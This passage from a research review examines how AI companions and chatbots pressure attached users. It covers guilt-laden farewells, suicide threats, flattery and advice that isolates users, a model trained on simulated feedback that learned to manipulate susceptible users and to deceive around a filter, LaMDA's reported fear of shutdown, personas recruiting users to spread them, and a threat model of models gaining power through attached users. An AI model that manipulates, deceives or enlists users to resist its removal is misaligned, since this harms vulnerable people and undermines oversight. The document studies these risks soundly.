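The mix of tactics also suggests that nobody had optimised it. In the audit, guilt and restraint together appeared more than twice as often as the curiosity hook, but in the experiment they kept people for less time and made far more of them want to quit. A company that had tested its farewells on customers probably wouldn't have chosen that mix, unless its data showed that guilt works much better on regular users than on strangers.

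The companies' sources of income don't clearly explain the differences in rates. PolyBuzz and Talkie, the two apps with the highest rates, both carry advertisements, but so does Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five. Flourish's clean record shows that a chatbot can let users leave without pressure, and De Freitas and colleagues take it as evidence that a company's aims shape its product. However, Flourish is only one app, and a wellness coach has less occasion than a fictional lover to role-play physically stopping a user from leaving.

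Companies could answer the question from their own records, which would show whether they had tested different farewells and kept the ones that delayed people longest. Outsiders could learn something by saying goodbye to the underlying model with and without the company's instructions, if they have access to both the model and the instructions. If the pleading appeared only with the instructions, the instructions would be the cause. If it appeared either way, it would come from the model's training, and the company's responsibility would depend on what it did after finding out. Repeating the audit would show which companies have changed their apps' replies since the paper became public in 2025.

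## Diaries and chat logs: pressure inside long relationships

The people in the farewell experiments had known Jessie for only minutes. To find out what a companion writes to someone who has loved it for months, researchers have to interview users or read their chats. They can't control what happens in either, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment for establishing causes, but it comes from people who could lose a relationship they valued.

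### Sixteen young adults with AI partners

Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker of the University of Washington interviewed 16 people whose romance with an AI began when they were between 18 and 25. Six had relationships with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and the rest used companion apps. Nine of the relationships had lasted at least six months. After the interview, 12 participants had a week to screenshot key moments from their old chats, such as a bedtime conversation or an argument. A thirteenth shared a complete chat history.

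In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker sort the chatbots' behaviour into three groups. The first, "manufacturing intimacy", includes speeding up the relationship, agreeing with everything and claiming to be real. One woman's chatbot wrote her an essay and added thanks to "my human partner". When she asked what that meant, it asked whether she would be willing to be its partner, and she said yes. Another woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it called backing away "a very smart thing to do". She said she then trusted it more and asked for its judgement more often.

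"Fostering co-dependency" covers a companion's claims that it needs the user and its promises that it will always be there. When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began asking about its worries. Another companion kept asking a woman whether she really loved it, even though she repeatedly swore that she did.

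"Violating relational boundaries" covers jealousy, unwanted sexual messages and provoked arguments. In the worst case, a woman wanted to break up with her Character.AI companion, and it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't a real person, but the message badly frightened her. The relationship has since ended and she is afraid to try another, so the threat hurt her and didn't keep her as a user.

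Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. Some of these patterns, such as pop-ups that make people feel guilty for declining an offer, are older than modern chatbots.

The evidence from the interviews does not always meet the definition. A threat that drives a customer away does not obviously serve the product. Chen and Hiniker also write that companions are designed to hold on to their users, but they saw conversations, not the companies' instructions or training methods. Another user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill man in a book.

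### What companions wrote about other people

The accounts are most useful where a companion commented on someone else in the user's life, because the user could then go along with the comment or not.

| Situation | What the companion wrote | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| A woman mentioned her boyfriend | It asked why she had "another man" | Told it he was her "boy best friend", and still travelled to his city |
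| She was in his city | It asked why she was with someone else, and wrote "I could be better" | Disliked the messages, but kept the companion |
| A woman was dressing for a party | It told her to change, because the dress would attract attention | Not reported; she later left the companion |
| A woman's parents opposed her going to a concert | They might not understand what it meant to her, but it would always support her | Not reported |
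| A woman wanted to go out and meet people | It agreed that she should, but added "you always have me" | Later made many friends at college |

Nobody in the published accounts describes dropping a friend or partner because an AI companion asked them to. The woman whose companion acted jealous lied to it and kept her boyfriend. This fits reactance theory, but people who gave in to such a demand might be the least willing to tell a researcher about it.

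Some participants did withdraw from other people, mostly without any demand from the companion. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes how the same 16 people's relationships developed and affected them. The woman who later made friends at college had spent the preceding exam season texting her companion every night and had stopped joining calls with her friends. The woman whose parents opposed the concert now turned to her companion first for emotional support and had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend. She called him "probably the biggest victim" but did not think it was a big problem. A third woman said she could accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family because she had already had an ideal relationship with her AI.

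In these cases, the companion seems to have drawn people away by being pleasant and always available, which isn't evidence that the users were obeying it.

Chen and Hiniker cite a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Such use could affect their human relationships. Randomised trials are the best way to test whether it does, but their results differ. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* cites one, *Love, Actually?*, which found that companions took time and energy away from human relationships for some groups, whereas the 21-day trial of daily chatbot conversations found no overall effect. Both could be right if companions draw some users away from people and make little difference to most.

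### Benefits, advice and returning after a break-up

Most of the 16 thought their AI relationship had been good for them overall. They reported more confidence, less anxiety and better control of their emotions. A man whose former girlfriend had not liked him talking to anyone said his companion encouraged him to live his own life. The woman whose chatbot had taken up her evenings one summer later made friends at college, and she credited its pep talks, in which it told her to "just go and talk to people".

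Two participants changed their medical treatment. One woman, who struggled with depression and anxiety, took her medication more regularly because her companion nudged her. A man whose companion suggested ways to manage stress, such as physical activity, stopped both his anxiety medication and his therapy. He was pleased with the result, and the paper doesn't indicate that the chatbot told him to stop either. Still, the two cases show that much can depend on the quality of a companion's advice when someone relies on it for their health.

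Sometimes the user pressured the chatbot. When one woman told DeepSeek that she loved it, it gently turned her down and advised her to love someone in the real world. She kept declaring her love for three or four days, told it that its refusals were hurting her, and finally got it to agree. A company that wanted to prevent such relationships would therefore have to make sure its model kept refusing through days of pleading.

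Seven of the 16 broke up with their companions, and five of them went back. One compared life without her companion to drug withdrawal, and others said they had been lonely. These are signs of dependence in Emerson's sense, but a company gains when a user returns even if the companion never sends a message asking them to.

Four participants wondered whether their companion might exist outside the digital world, or believed that it might. One told his companion that he would go to it when he died. Most of the others treated their imagined future together as an enjoyable fiction.

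The sample is too small and unusual for any of these proportions to apply to users in general. Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and wrote directly to people who had posted about their AI relationships. Participants chose which chats to show, and may have left out boring ones as well as embarrassing ones. The researchers did not interview a comparable group of young adults without AI partners, some of whom would also have seen less of their friends during exams.

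### Nineteen chat histories from people who felt harmed

Complete chat histories avoid some of this selection. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The researchers found some of these people through a survey, and others through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Where they could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

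The team defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash look for each one. Gemini classified 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbots' messages as claiming or implying that the chatbot was sentient. Both figures are probably too high. In a check on 280 randomly chosen messages, Gemini found the behaviour it was looking for 49 times, while human raters, by majority vote, found it only 25 times.

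Every user expressed friendship towards the chatbot. The paper gives the number who expressed romantic interest as 19 in one place and 15 in another. After a romantic message from either side, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or it may tend to come up in conversations that would have been long anyway.

Moore and colleagues also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express romantic interest within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds that it would claim sentience were 3.9 times the baseline. But the odds that the user would express a delusion were only 0.4 times the baseline.

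That isn't good evidence that affection protects people from delusions. The definition of delusional thinking left out sexual role-play unless the user clearly endorsed a false belief, which lowers the count in romantic passages. Three messages is also a very short time for a belief to change. The chat histories do show that delusions can grow without romance. Some users treated the chatbot as a research partner and came to believe they had made impossible discoveries.

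The study can't show whether attached users are more likely to become deluded, because the team excluded chat logs with no sign of delusion. This left out users who were attached to a chatbot but not deluded.

Individual cases show more clearly how a chatbot can weaken other people's influence. One user questioned whether the AI was sentient and cited articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this evidence, then convinced the user that they were in danger for discovering something others wanted to suppress. Another user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and threatened to kill the people he held responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to. In response to 82 messages expressing violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged the thoughts a third of the time and discouraged violence only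 17% of the time.

A bond like this doesn't always benefit the company. One user told the chatbot they would stop paying "the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here". Another participant, though, decided to stand by the chatbot after realising it might have lied, because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

These problems extend beyond GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes a test built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and finds that newer chatbots still produce the behaviours associated with these spirals.

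### When users hand their judgement to Claude

A study of people who report harm can't show how common such harm is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Claude's maker, Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, one Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest, so no researcher read a specific person's chat.

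The model rated whether each conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over their decisions. It also rated four conditions that might make these effects more likely. The table shows how often the model gave the most serious rating, using figures from a summary by Anthropic.

| What the model rated as severe | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
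| Potential to replace the user's value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to take over the user's decisions | 1 in 6,000 |
| User's vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| User's attachment to the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| User's dependence on the AI in daily life | 1 in 2,500 |
| User's treatment of the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with a severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to undermine the user's judgement in one of the three ways, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

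The model then flagged conversations with signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 700 of the 1.5 million, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, or about 270, they appeared to have acted against their own values, and the sign was usually that they expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, and later told Claude "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things".

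The more attached users seemed, the more often their conversations had the potential to undermine their judgement. When that potential was at least moderate, signs of actual harm also became more common as attachment rose. Of the four conditions, attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the strongest links with actual harm. This is the most direct evidence so far that people who are attached to a chatbot are more likely to believe or act on what it tells them, and it comes from a general assistant, not a companion app.

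The link may be partly an artefact of the method. The model rated one conversation at a time, so it could detect harm only if the user mentioned it there. Someone who treats Claude as a partner is more likely to come back and describe how the message to their sister went, while a less attached user might send the same message, regret it and never tell Claude. The model also rated attachment and harm from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could raise both ratings. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

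The topic of conversation matters too. Attached users most often gave Claude the role of substitute therapist. Such users naturally discuss family quarrels and break-ups, and bad advice about these can do more damage than bad advice about a spreadsheet.

Claude influenced these users by giving overconfident advice, unlike a companion that begs someone not to leave. When users asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", it called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story, and wrote "you must leave" or "block them". Some users ended relationships based on these judgments. Others had Claude script their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and tell them how many hours to wait before replying.

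Anthropic concludes that users gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with it. This conclusion suits the company, but it fits the examples, in which users keep coming back for instructions. It is less convincing where Claude told someone to leave a partner, because a user who asks for an opinion hasn't asked to be told what to do. Either way, these users ended up with a damaged relationship without anyone having to exploit the bond.

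In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with at least a moderate potential to undermine judgement got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed above it when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that relied on such ratings would therefore learn about some harms but get positive feedback on conversations that caused others.

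### Attachment or vulnerability

Vulnerability could explain much of the link between attachment and harm. Someone who has just lost a job and a partner may grow attached to a chatbot because it is available at three in the morning, and may also follow bad advice because they are exhausted.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 users are vulnerable, and that 20% of the vulnerable users become attached, compared with 2% of the others. Suppose also that 10% of vulnerable users and 1% of the others act on bad advice, whether or not they are attached. About 5.7% of the attached users would then act on bad advice, compared with 1.7% of the unattached ones, so attachment would seem to more than triple the risk even though it had no effect.

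Sharma and colleagues rated vulnerability as well as attachment, so they could compare attached and unattached users who were equally vulnerable. That would help, although a model can't detect a crisis that the user doesn't mention. Following the same people over several months would help more, because it would show whether they acted on Claude's advice more often after they became attached. The published study can't show this because it treats each conversation separately.

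Researchers outside the companies have even less to work with, because chats are private. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is reading court documents from cases of alleged harm and exploring simulated conversations between chatbots and artificial users. Lindahl presents it only as a possibility that attachment makes people more open to harmful suggestions. Court documents cover only cases serious enough to reach a lawyer. Simulations can show how a chatbot behaves as a relationship develops, including whether it starts to plead or to criticise the user's friends, but simulated users have no real friendships at risk and can't show how often a real person would give in.

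## How training can produce models that use emotional pressure

Chat logs don't show why a chatbot put emotional pressure on its users. Possible sources include the company's instructions, imitation of fiction, and training that rewards whatever users like.

### How users' approval shapes a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text in a huge collection of human writing, then train it on examples of good replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines signals such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

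When a user describes a quarrel with her sister, a chatbot might take her side and say how much it enjoys their talks, or it might ask how the sister sees it. If users give the flattering reply a thumbs-up more often, training on those ratings will favour it whether or not it is good for them. Even a rare kind of reply can become the most common this way. If flattering replies start at 5% and each round of training doubles their odds, they make up 17% of replies after two rounds and 63% after five.

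Real users seem to reward such replies, since they gave thumbs-up ratings to conversations in which Claude risked undermining their judgement. First reactions are also a poor guide to what people will like later. In the four-week British trial, people at first found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, but most of that difference faded. Kirk and colleagues conclude that training on short-term preferences overestimates people's lasting approval of such behaviour.

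A company can make emotional pressure more likely by tuning its product to increase the time users spend on it. It might reward the model for replies that lead to longer conversations, or test two versions on its customers and keep the one they use more. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, as an example of a product explicitly optimised for engagement. They compare giving users what they want in the moment to handing a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit.

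Training a model on user ratings may teach it different behavior from training it on time spent. In the farewell experiments, people who read a guilt-inducing plea were more inclined to quit the app, so training on ratings should make such pleas rarer. Messages that hinted at "one more thing" without saying what it was kept people longest and didn't put them off, so a model trained to increase time spent could easily learn to use them. Neither signal explains well why a companion would threaten its user or describe grabbing them by the arm.

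### Instructions and role-play

Fiction is a more likely source of the threats, as the wording of some farewell messages suggests. A model playing a jealous lover may make threats because such characters do so in fiction, even if training never rewarded it for making them. Knox and colleagues list training data that displays a harmful trait as one possible cause of that trait. Another is designing for believability, which means encouraging users to suspend their disbelief about a companion's feelings.

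Jihong Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, tested a related behaviour, in which a model invents a past to build rapport. When the user's message described a personal experience and invited the model to respond in kind, a reasoning model made up a life story in about 40% of turns, with details such as pets, a working-class childhood and a recent break-up. It still did so in 22% of turns when given an ordinary assistant's instructions. Adding one instruction not to claim a past cut the rate from 39% to 1%. This deception can therefore occur without a company ordering it, but a company that knows about it can probably stop most of it with one sentence. Chen couldn't determine from the data whether the invented stories make users more dependent.

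When a company's written instructions become public, they are the clearest evidence of what it intended. Knox and colleagues mention Meta's internal rules, which explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. The rules permitted these interactions without requiring them, but the permission was a decision people made, not a side effect of training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

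The best-documented case of training for user approval going wrong in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. Many users later mourned GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out. The updated version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

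The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. This early assessment included no comparison that isolated the effect of the new signal.

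The checks before launch failed for a similar reason. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update on the basis of the positive results. If users' approval had helped to distort the model, testing whether users liked it was unlikely to reveal the problem.

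OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy at the time, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. After the withdrawal, the company promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for delaying a release.

### Training models to be warm

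Flattery may also arise when a company only wants a friendlier tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

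The warm versions made more errors on all four tests. The gap depended on what the researchers added to the question.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm versions |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 points |
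| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. (The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions.)

Telling the model that the user felt close to it did not significantly change the gap. The warm versions did worst with users who were unhappy rather than attached, but a single sentence about closeness is a poor test of the attachment a user might develop over a year of conversation.

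When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so the training process alone doesn't explain the warm versions' errors. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Except for the smallest model, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably miss the problem.

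It is less clear whether warmth has to reduce accuracy. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training also makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into breaking their safety rules, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect on their own test. Cheung and Yang ask whether the training examples are at fault, and try pairing disagreeable users with warm, calming replies. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. Much of the damage may come from training conversations in which the kind reply also agrees with the user.

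### A model that singled out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in training a chatbot on user approval. The researchers repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models. Some of these users asked for support with a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and gave good ratings if the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior. The model's replies were almost entirely safe at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging these users to do harmful things.

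The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others were independent and rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and to treat everyone else properly. It scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before training.

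Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. But in a task where the chatbot had to book tickets and the booking system failed, the filter only changed the form of the deception. Instead of learning to claim that the booking had gone through, as it did without the filter, the model learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by casting doubt on the weather in New York.

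The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people reward harmful replies. The descriptions of the susceptible users also gave the model clues that they were susceptible. A companion app wouldn't need to supply such descriptions, because users would reveal the same clues over months of confiding in it. The 2% result is a good reason for developers to report separately how a model treats dependent users.

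### Relationship-seeking in 100 models

Kirk and colleagues also checked whether ordinary models had become more relationship-seeking. They gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score every reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

In the team's other tests, raising the steering strength λ by one unit added about 2.4 points on a similar scale. A year's rise was therefore roughly equal to the effect of raising λ by 0.4, slightly less than the increase from the unsteered model to the setting that produced the most attachment in the British trial. The comparison is rough because a different model scored those tests.

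One would expect this trend if companies trained on users' approval, but it doesn't show that they did. Some companies deliberately make their models friendly. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a warm relationship with users. The team also built the prompt set to bring out differences in relationship-seeking, so the scores don't measure how models behave in everyday use. A rise in friendliness also isn't the same as a rise in emotional pressure, and the data end in 2025, so they don't cover later models.

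### Testing whether models keep their distance

Other tests measure behaviour closer to what worries critics of companion apps. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) presents a benchmark of 368 messages based on Reddit users' accounts of their bonds with AI. In one message, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them. Another model then rates whether the chatbot's reply encourages companionship, such as by claiming feelings or prolonging the conversation, or keeps a boundary, such as by pointing the user to other people.

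All four models tested encouraged companionship more than they kept boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 leaned furthest towards companionship and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least. Among the replies that encouraged companionship, the rarest kind presented the AI as better than people. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist when users treated it as a partner or friend, but among the least likely to set boundaries when users revealed a vulnerability such as loneliness or grief. A company's model could therefore score well on the benchmark for resisting these roles but badly for setting boundaries with vulnerable users, which matters more.

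The benchmark counts follow-up questions as a way of retaining users, but a good friend would ask them too, so it is useful to compare the models with people. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) scored eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, against people who had given emotional support in a public collection of conversations. All eight models were more sycophantic than the human supporters and did more to prolong the conversation. The models and humans differed much less in how much they isolated users, and some models scored lower than the humans. The models' conversations didn't cover the same subjects as the humans' conversations. Kaffee and colleagues also found that longer replies are more likely to show any of these traits, so part of the gap may be due to the length of the chatbots' replies.

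Kwok and colleagues also tested whether earlier confessions affect later replies. They had a model play users who revealed more or less about themselves, then compared the chatbots' replies to messages of the same emotional depth. About 14% of 832 comparisons differed significantly. In one conversation, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then moved on to schoolwork. When the user needed to find a document several messages later, the model advised them what to do if searching for it set off another attack. That reply could be attentive or intrusive, but a benchmark of single messages would not detect this carryover from earlier confessions.

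Chen used a more specific measure, a scale from 0, for a reply that sends the user towards other people, to 6, for one that presents the AI as their only support. Human raters agreed well about extreme replies (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all about those in the middle. Showing judge models the whole conversation didn't improve their agreement. A reply such as "I'm here with you" may harm someone with no friends but not someone with many. One of Chen's own examples is a reply that was rated fully secure on another test but scored 4 on this scale for promising unconditional availability. A score of 4 falls in the range where people disagree, which undermines the example.

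Chen's stronger result comes from comparing two extremes. Chen first used instructions to make small open models either act as the user's main support or keep boundaries, then replaced those instructions with generic ones and continued both conversations with identical neutral messages. The two kinds of conversation stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point index. If larger models behave the same way, a company that deletes a manipulative instruction may not repair conversations already under way. A test that removes an app's instructions to see whether they caused the pleading would also need to start with an empty chat.

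### A habit or a goal

A model could learn to use emotional pressure without wanting anything. It might only have a habit, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain situations, such as pleading when someone says goodbye. A model with the goal of keeping its user would choose whatever tactic served that goal, and would try another if the first failed. Changing the rewards should weaken a habit, but a model with a goal might behave well in tests and pursue the goal again afterwards.

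In the booking experiment, the model developed another way to avoid a bad rating when the filter removed its lies. This is only weak evidence that the model had a goal, because training produced the new tactic over many rounds of trial and error. It would be stronger evidence if a finished model immediately got around an obstacle it had never encountered in training.

Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied to susceptible users. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when it planned to deceive them. The researchers treat this result cautiously because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its reply. The model may have learned to produce these justifications along with the harmful behaviour.

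One of Chen's tests provides modest evidence that the models did not have a goal of remaining the user's only support. A model with that goal should steer the conversation back after messages disrupt it. Chen's models barely did so while the disruptive messages remained in the chat, and recovered only when Chen deleted them. Their stance seems to have depended on what was in the conversation. However, these models were small, and a more capable one might wait before steering back.

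Better evidence would be a companion that discouraged a friendship because this would make the user depend on it more a month later, even though it got poor ratings for doing so at the time. Researchers would need to see this in situations unlike its training, and check whether it stopped when there were signs that the model was being watched. They could also look inside the model for a representation of the user's dependence and suppress it. If flattery, pleading and criticism of friends all weakened together, a shared aim would be one possible explanation. Another would be separate habits learned from the same conversations, which could easily change together, as sycophancy and relationship-seeking did under Kirk and colleagues' steering vector.

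## Attached users as a route by which AI could steer people and institutions

Many of the people who mourned GPT-4o in August 2025 also campaigned to get it back, and OpenAI gave in within days. If attached users can change a company's decision about a model, then the model, or whoever controls it, might be able to use them to change other decisions.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original version. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025).

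Users protested immediately when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said the model had helped them through "some of the darkest periods of my life". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to restore it for some subscribers. By 12 August every paying user could select it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

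In a post reproduced in Kellogg (2025), *Bluesky Thread*, Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He expected that many people would one day trust ChatGPT with their most important decisions, which made him uneasy, though he thought it could be good.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that newer models now had more personality and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). If that figure includes free users, who couldn't select the model, it understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could. Even 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000 people.

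Campaigners in the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice (*#keep4o Community Press Release*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that when Altman appeared on a live podcast, a host remarked that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time.

### What the campaigners wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, posted between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed a bond with GPT-4o, such as by calling it a friend, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some posts did both, and well over half fitted none of Lai's categories. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai did not exclude automated ones.

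Users demanded rights or a say in the decision in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 15% of other posts. Grief was not significantly more common in the posts that mentioned a loss of choice. Reactance theory predicts this kind of anger whenever a company takes an option away, so part of the protest may have had little to do with affection.

Wu followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% cited the style or quality of its replies, and 29% cited users' rights. The most common demand was for OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them. Wu used a small version of GPT-4o to sort the posts and has so far checked only its sorting of the reasons against a human's judgement, on a sample of 200. Agreement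 was moderate to good for the main reasons.

The campaign succeeded in August 2025 but failed in February 2026, when posting was at its highest, so the volume of protest doesn't explain the earlier success. In August the sudden change had also upset people who used GPT-4o for work, and OpenAI said some subscribers needed more time to move their creative projects. By February OpenAI had friendlier models to offer and few remaining GPT-4o users to lose.

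### Loyalty and requests

Lai and Wu read public posts, not private chats, so they can't tell whether GPT-4o ever asked anyone to defend it. People often protest the loss of something they love without being told to. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote in August 2025 that many private messages pleading for the model's return were "clearly written by 4o". Another user replied that they weren't. Even if GPT-4o wrote them, the senders may have asked it to, as they would for any other letter. Evidence of steering would be a user joining a campaign after the model was the first to raise the idea in a chat.

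An earlier case falls between loyalty and obedience. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, went public with concerns about the well-being of the company's chatbot LaMDA. According to Knox and colleagues, the chatbot had reportedly said that it feared being turned off and wanted to be recognized as a person. Lemoine sought a lawyer to represent it and disclosed confidential information, and Google fired him. LaMDA's words seem to have moved him, but a model trained on human writing can easily express a fear of death without feeling it or planning to recruit an engineer.

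*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) contains the most direct reports of chatbots getting users to act for them. Adele Lopez read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts for it. The users believed that they had "awakened" a persona in their chatbot, usually GPT-4o, and the reports surged in early April 2025. A typical user first introduced the persona online and posted its manifesto, then took on a project with it. Some spread "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Some made "spores", files that let a persona resume in a new conversation or on another company's model. Others founded online communities or campaigned for AI rights. Many manifestos were explicitly meant to end up in the training data of future models.

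Lopez believes the personas directed these projects, since most of the users did not seem like people who would have started one alone. But Lopez found few transcripts, and in those the user had often begun by pasting in a seed prompt from the internet. Someone who does that is already looking for an awakened AI. In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez mentions 115 recorded cases and guesses that the total is between 2,000 and tens of thousands.

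Attachment's role is also unclear. Romantic and sexual role-play did not seem to make people more susceptible, although many of the relationships became romantic later. Lopez found that susceptibility was more strongly linked to heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, to mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and to an interest in mysticism. For some users, a shared belief may have come before the bond.

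One commenter objected to the word "parasitic", arguing that users who think the personas are conscious and in danger are helping voluntarily, out of misguided altruism. Lopez replied that users also act from a sense of self-importance that the chatbot feeds, and that consent doesn't make the relationship harmless. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a person can freely choose to help while relying on false beliefs that the chatbot encouraged.

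### From attachment to power in five steps

These episodes are sometimes taken as early signs of a larger danger. The argument for that danger has five premises:

1. Many people have a bond with the same model.
2. The bond makes them more likely to do what the model asks.
3. The model, or whoever controls it, has an aim that these people could further.
4. Some of them hold useful positions, or enough of them can act together.
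5. The influence is hard to notice, so nobody stops it in time.

The evidence for the five is very uneven.

### How many people share a bond with one model

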